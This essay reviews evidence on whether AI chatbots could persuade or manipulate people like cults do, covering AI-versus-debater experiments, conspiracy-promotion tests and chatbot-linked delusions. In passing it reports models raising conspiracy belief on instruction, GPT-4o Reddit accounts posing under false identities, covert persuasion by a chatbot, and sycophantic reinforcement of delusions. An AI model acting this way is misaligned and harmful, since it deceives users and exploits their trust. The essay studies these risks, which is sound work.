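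A chatbot is a fairly direct answer to the question of scale because it can hold millions of these conversations at once. It also doesn't need to compete for attention when users start the conversation themselves. The bottleneck argument, though good against floods of articles, is therefore much weaker against an assistant that someone already consults every day. Mercier said of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, "LLMs in particular I don't know much about," and added that he might be underestimating them for that reason.

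In a footnote to their 2023 article, Simon, Altay and Mercier mention the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with large numbers of people and then feed them misinformation. They set it aside as entirely speculative. Yet this possibility matters most on Mercier's own theory of conversion, because he thinks people take up a new faith for the relationships it offers. In *Reasoning Runs on Trust*, a February 2026 TrustTalk interview, he explains why personal and local relationships often succeed where messages from institutions fail. How far this should reassure us about AI depends on whether people come to treat a chatbot more like an institution or more like a friend.

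Mercier's co-author Simon now accepts that AI models can persuade people. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) writes that models seem to have become very good at it, but that turning this into real influence outside experiments may be harder.

### From failed cults to AI

Gwern Branwen began his notes on cults as work for the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, he concludes that brainwashing as most people understand it has almost no effect, and that conversions last when the group gives its members something they value. He argues that if cults kept the people they recruited, they would have grown exponentially and taken over the world long ago. He quotes a critic of the mind-control theory on Steven Hassan, a former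 Moonie and well-known proponent of the theory. Hassan's centre set each member a goal of one new recruit a month. If every member had met that goal and nobody had left, a single member would have become about 4,000 in a year, and more than the population of the world in under three years. Hassan recruited two people in his first three months.

The growth argument rules out a strong technique that takes little effort and is easy to repeat on strangers, but not one that works on only a few people or takes a lot of a recruiter's time. Gwern also writes that cults have "retention rates in the single percentage point range", but most of his figures are percentages of everyone who met the group or came to a workshop, not of those who joined.

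Gwern draws a narrow lesson for AI. He says that controlling uploaded human brains (copies of people's brains running on computers) won't be as easy as applying classic brainwashing, because classic brainwashing doesn't work. That follows from the evidence, but the evidence doesn't show that nothing else could work on an uploaded brain, or that a machine couldn't be more persuasive than a Moonie recruiter, and Gwern doesn't say there that it does. Readers who treat the failure of cults as proof that superpersuasion is impossible are also assuming that human recruiters had already come close to the limit of what talk can do.

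The philosopher Dan Williams gives a reason why the limit might be low. He argues that much of what looks like persuasion is a market in justifications, where pundits and propagandists supply people with reasons for what they already want to believe. If he is right, better arguments will mostly go to people who already agree with them, and could harden opinions without changing many. This is plausible for party politics, where people have sides to defend, but it applies less to questions on which they have no side and just want an answer.

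### A filter built for human speakers

The most direct objection to using Mercier's theory against fears of AI is that evolution and experience shaped the filter for judging other humans. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, accepts that human defences generally work and asks why they might fail against AI. A person who talks fluently about a hard subject has usually thought about it, and one who is patient and helpful probably cares, because helping takes up her time. A language model is fluent whether or not it is right, and it gives up nothing by being patient. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals", because the model really has them but they don't carry the information they would carry in a person.

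People have learned to discount claims that are easy to make when they come from advertisers, who obviously want to sell something. A chatbot shows no such motive, although the company that runs it may have one. Maynard adds that users may ask the chatbot whether an argument is good or a source is reliable, and so rely on it to do the checking. Training also tends to make models agree with their users, and this looks less like flattery when the model has no apparent reason to flatter.

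Maynard and Mercier disagree about how people respond to claims by default. Maynard holds that people provisionally accept what they hear unless something triggers doubt. Mercier holds that a claim triggers doubt whenever it clashes with what someone believes, whoever makes it. Some evidence favours Maynard, who cites experiments in which easily processed statements seemed truer to people even when they knew better. But making a statement seem truer is a much smaller effect than getting someone to leave her family. Maynard's worry seems strongest for the many small questions on which a user has no firm view, and weakest for the kind of conversion that made people afraid of cults.

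He calls the idea a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly, and he limits it to AI that its makers intend to be helpful, which excludes deliberate manipulation. Two recent findings fit parts of it. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports that people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and changed their minds more, than those who thought the same replies came from a human. The first group saw little point in arguing with something whose opinions they took to be fixed. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, partly because they use AI more and trust themselves to catch its mistakes. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, found that the people whom models persuaded tended to trust the models more and to enjoy effortful thinking more,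 which is at least consistent with his guess.

Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* offers Mercier's defenders a good reply. Stafford points out that in one election experiment the models relied mostly on civility and facts, which should change people's minds according to the theory of open vigilance. But people can judge whether an argument is coherent much more easily than whether its facts are true. The most persuasive AI arguments tend to be the least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

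The other reply is that vigilance is partly learned. People became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and they may do the same with chatbots. Maynard expects the effects he describes to shrink when people have been warned, know the subject well, compare several sources, or repeatedly catch the chatbot making errors. But people can learn from errors only if they notice them. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice on mending a tap will soon find out, but they may never discover that it invented a statistic on which they based a political opinion.

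## The case that AI could out-persuade any cult, tested against experiments

The blogger nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that one could become a "super-Hubbard" who would win over everybody. On this view, even the cleverest founder might not be able to build a cult that attracts people who would normally never join one.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that the most extreme case anyone has seen is rarely the most extreme case possible. In his example, Socrates might have concluded from Athenian winters that nothing gets colder than about 40°F. Physicists found the real lower limit through experiments and a theory that explained why there is one. Nobody has such a theory for persuasion, so Alexander assumes there is room above the best known manipulator. His argument is a good reason not to treat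 Hubbard as the limit, but it doesn't establish how much room there is, or whether an AI could use it to convert most people or only a few more.

Alexander also argued that Hubbard looks like the limit only because we stop calling people cult leaders once they succeed on a large enough scale. Hitler joined a party with 55 members and became dictator of Germany. Muhammad, whom Alexander doesn't accuse of manipulation, started by converting his family and friends and ruled Arabia by the time he died. Alexander is right about the label, which weakens Gwern's argument that cults with a working technique would have taken over the world. A few small sects did become world religions, but people who study cults don't count them.

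These examples are poor evidence of what one person can do by talking. The Nazis' best result in a free election was 37 per cent, in July 1932, and conservative politicians then made Hitler chancellor. The lands that Muslim armies conquered took generations to become mostly Muslim. Once a leader has an army or a state, people have reasons to follow him besides what he says. Alexander answers that discontent is common and there has been only one Hitler. But we would expect that rarity too if such a rise takes both a gifted speaker and a great deal of luck. In that case, an AI could copy only the speaker's skill.

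Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds it absurd to think that humans are near the limit of persuasion. He imagines an AI that can imitate the best human persuaders and also has abilities no human has. It would read every signal correctly, have unlimited time to think, know far more, test its next lines on simulated listeners, and never make a stupid or emotional mistake. He says this would be a "persuasion monster", and that the only real question is how soon it will arrive.

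This argument works only if persuasion is limited by the persuader's skill. It may not be, because a listener can change the subject or leave, whereas a chess player has to answer a good move. Some of the abilities on Mowshowitz's list may also matter less than he expects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covered 19 models and more than 42,000 people in Britain. According to Simon's summary, tailoring the argument to a person's attitudes and background did little, while including more facts helped. The result can't refute Mowshowitz, because those models were much cruder than the machine he has in mind, but it suggests that knowing the listener helps less than the popular picture of a master manipulator implies.

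### One in a thousand

Even a weak persuader could win many converts if it talked to enough people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. By Barker's figures, at most about one in 1,000 visitors to the Unification Church's British centres were still with it several years later. The same share of OpenAI's weekly users would be 1.2 million people.

The arithmetic is correct, but Barker's rate can't simply be carried over to chatbot users. Just under 4 per cent of her workshop guests were members after two years, and 4 per cent of 1.2 billion is 48 million, forty times the earlier figure. The answers differ because the two rates describe different groups. People who open ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet belong to neither group, and nobody is trying to recruit them. Barker's converts also got a household, friends and a job, which a chatbot can't provide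 by itself. But a visitor might spend an hour at a centre, whereas people use a chatbot for years and tell it a great deal about themselves. A chatbot that did try to recruit could therefore have a higher or lower rate.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Estimating how many people AI could recruit requires both rates. If one in 100 of 1.2 billion users met a serious attempt at recruitment, and one in 1,000 of those joined, there would be 12,000 converts.

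Reach still matters a good deal, because an effect too rare for any experiment to detect could do serious harm. Among 1.2 billion users, one in a million is 1,200 people, more than died at Jonestown. Unlike the people at Jonestown, they would be scattered around the world, and most would never meet.

### AI against skilled persuaders

The best evidence on whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans comes from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

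The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. There were also 19 professional canvassers, and 87 members of the public who had done best in a persuasion tournament with more than 1,000 entrants.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
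|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders scored above the AI's average. The AI also did well with people who started out opposed, which is relevant to nostalgebraist's doubt. It persuaded 48 per cent of them to agree with the proposal, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of humans. But agreeing with a public policy proposal requires far less of a person than joining a cult.

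Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by inviting the debaters back and giving them about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This helped by about one point, which could be chance. Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length made a clearer difference, and the AI then tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54.

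The AI therefore seems to win mostly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well. The AI clearly beat the best humans available, so it fits the definition of superpersuasion for this kind of text conversation, but it did so with no more insight into people than a good debater has. This explanation is not very reassuring in practice, because nobody who wants to persuade people will slow their AI down.

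The participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Tomaino found that the AI's advantage grew when people knew, though on subjects as mild as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A more serious limit is that all the persuaders were strangers working by text. The Unification Church's recruiters had whole days, shared meals and a group of friendly people, and no experiment has compared an AI with that.

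In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Gifts of real money are stronger evidence than ratings on a scale. But people giving away pennies they had just received is weak evidence that an AI could get someone to hand over $6,000, as Molko did.

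Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested people from the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. They found no lasting effect on donations. The earlier experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, remained after a month. So a single conversation has a lasting effect, but a small one. Lifton's prisoners also drifted back towards their earlier beliefs after leaving the camps. Cults keep talking to their members every day, and nobody has yet measured what an AI could do if it openly argued with the same person every day for a year.

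### Whether the truth has an advantage

Mercier's theory of open vigilance gives us reason to hope that people are easier to persuade of true things than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI instructed to argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false.

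In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did about the same. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it. In Hackenburg's experiments, too, people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

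People's vigilance seems to have worked as Mercier describes and still failed to protect them, because they responded to evidence they had no way to check during the conversation. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports this reading. An AI told to reduce conspiracy beliefs without using evidence or reasoned argument lost much of its effect. Roughly halving the number of words it wrote made no detectable difference. This is in slight tension with Hackenburg's finding that more claims persuade better. But even the shorter version made about 18 claims per conversation, more than the slowed AI that tied with the debaters, so extra claims may matter less once there are already many.

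Other results from Costello and colleagues are more encouraging. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended lower than it had started. Arguments against a conspiracy theory moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent for arguments in favour. People were also much more willing to post against a theory after hearing it debunked than to post in its favour after hearing it defended, perhaps because they were more careful when their reputation was at stake.

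Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points but left the fall about as large as before. The rise shrank partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. The remaining rise is still worrying, because the model could mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out the context. Among newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points when told to, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy anyway and lowered belief by 14. Companies therefore have a lot of control over whether the models they train will mislead people on request.

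All these people began undecided, so the results don't show that an AI could talk a firm sceptic into a conspiracy theory. The corrections also came straight away, whereas someone who hears the false version at home may wait months for a correction or never get one.

### Slow and hidden influence

Singer thought that influence was strongest when it was hidden. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment that comes closer to testing this than anything else so far. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried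 to persuade them.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Kalla and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make users sit through an argument.

This is good evidence against the fear that assistants are slowly and invisibly changing everyone's politics, but weaker evidence against Singer. The hidden chatbot could argue its case only when users brought up economic policy, whereas a recruiter brings up the subject himself. Most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often, so they may have seen few of its arguments. The size of the gap may also depend partly on timing, because the effect of an open conversation fades. A better test of Singer's idea would let a chatbot steer conversations with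 people about their own lives, but such an experiment would be hard to run ethically.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Three writers who reviewed the evidence in autumn 2026 agreed that AI persuades well in experiments but doubted that it persuades well outside them. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026), who writes for the research organisation Forethought, puts AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. That seems low after Hackenburg's results, but Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, holding attention and inventing ideologies. These are closer to a cult founder's work than a 14-minute argument about policy is. He trusts his overall impression of AI's effects in the world more than the experiments, and says he is moderately uncertain.

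Linch also says experiments might understate what AI can do because most laboratories would not let it lie about who it is. A real manipulator would use such lies, as Molko's hosts did. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98 per cent of human users, but they used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

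Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections and found almost none. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising but lost heavily, and their opponents did better than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because AI-generated advertisements don't converse with voters, and polls can be wrong for many other reasons. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, in which none of the five campaigns reached many people. That report dates from 2024, when models were much less capable.

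His best evidence comes from a campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted a million voters would get 17,000 replies and between 1,700 and 3,400 long exchanges. That could matter in a very close race, but it is a small number for a technology that beats world champions when people listen to it.

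Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting people's attention is harder. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. That is a real saving, but an AI that could persuade people at will would cost far less.

Lack of attention is a good explanation for why unwanted texts and fake accounts failed. It can't explain the result of the eight-week experiment, where people were already using the chatbot and the more likely obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. Neither obstacle would protect someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day about the subject it is misleading them on.

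### Long private relationships and delusions

Long conversations with a chatbot are the closest parallel to Lifton's milieu control. Journalists and psychiatrists have described people who, over weeks of such conversations, came to believe that they had made a historic discovery, or that the chatbot was conscious and had chosen them for a mission. Some had stopped confiding in anyone else. They would then take each doubt to the chatbot, and if it tends to agree with its users, it may reinforce the delusion instead.

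Using a chatbot is very different from living in a prison cell or a commune, because nobody reports the user for a wrong thought, and friends and search engines are still available. The belief also tends to start with the user and is reinforced by a chatbot that agrees too readily, whereas the Chinese camps pressed one doctrine on everyone. This can ruin a life, but it produces thousands of separate delusions rather than a movement, unless somebody trains the model to push all its users the same way.

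The Harvard historian of science Rebecca Lemov thinks the older idea still applies. *The Instability of Truth* (Lemov, 2025) argues that brainwashing is more common than people think, can happen to anyone, and is hard to notice from inside, because "Brainwashing erases itself." She told Harvard's news site that elements of coercion and mind control appear in cults, social media, AI and even crypto culture. This is a sensible warning, since people caught up in a delusion are bad judges of it, but the theory has the same flaw as the Argentine prosecutors', because a user's denial could not count against it. The list is also too broad to show how strong the influence is in any one case.

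We can't learn that from case reports either. They describe people for whom something went badly wrong and leave out everyone who had similar conversations and was fine. Singer's evidence from former cult members had the same gap. Illness may also lead to heavy chatbot use, since someone who is becoming manic may well stay up all night talking to a chatbot. And with this many users, many cases will occur by coincidence. Suppose that one person in 5,000 develops a psychotic illness for the first time in a given year, which is a rough but reasonable figure. Then about 240,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users would develop one even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have been talking to a chatbot when it happened.

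The reports may still be right. A chatbot could make an illness start earlier or last longer, or turn a passing idea into a fixed one, and doctors who see such a patient may be right about the cause. One of Costello's participants became more confident in a theory about government chemtrails during one conversation, rising from 49 to 99 per cent, then fell to 10 per cent after a correction the researchers had planned in advance. To learn how often people at home become convinced like this and stay convinced, researchers would have to follow a large group of users from before any problems start, including those who never develop them.
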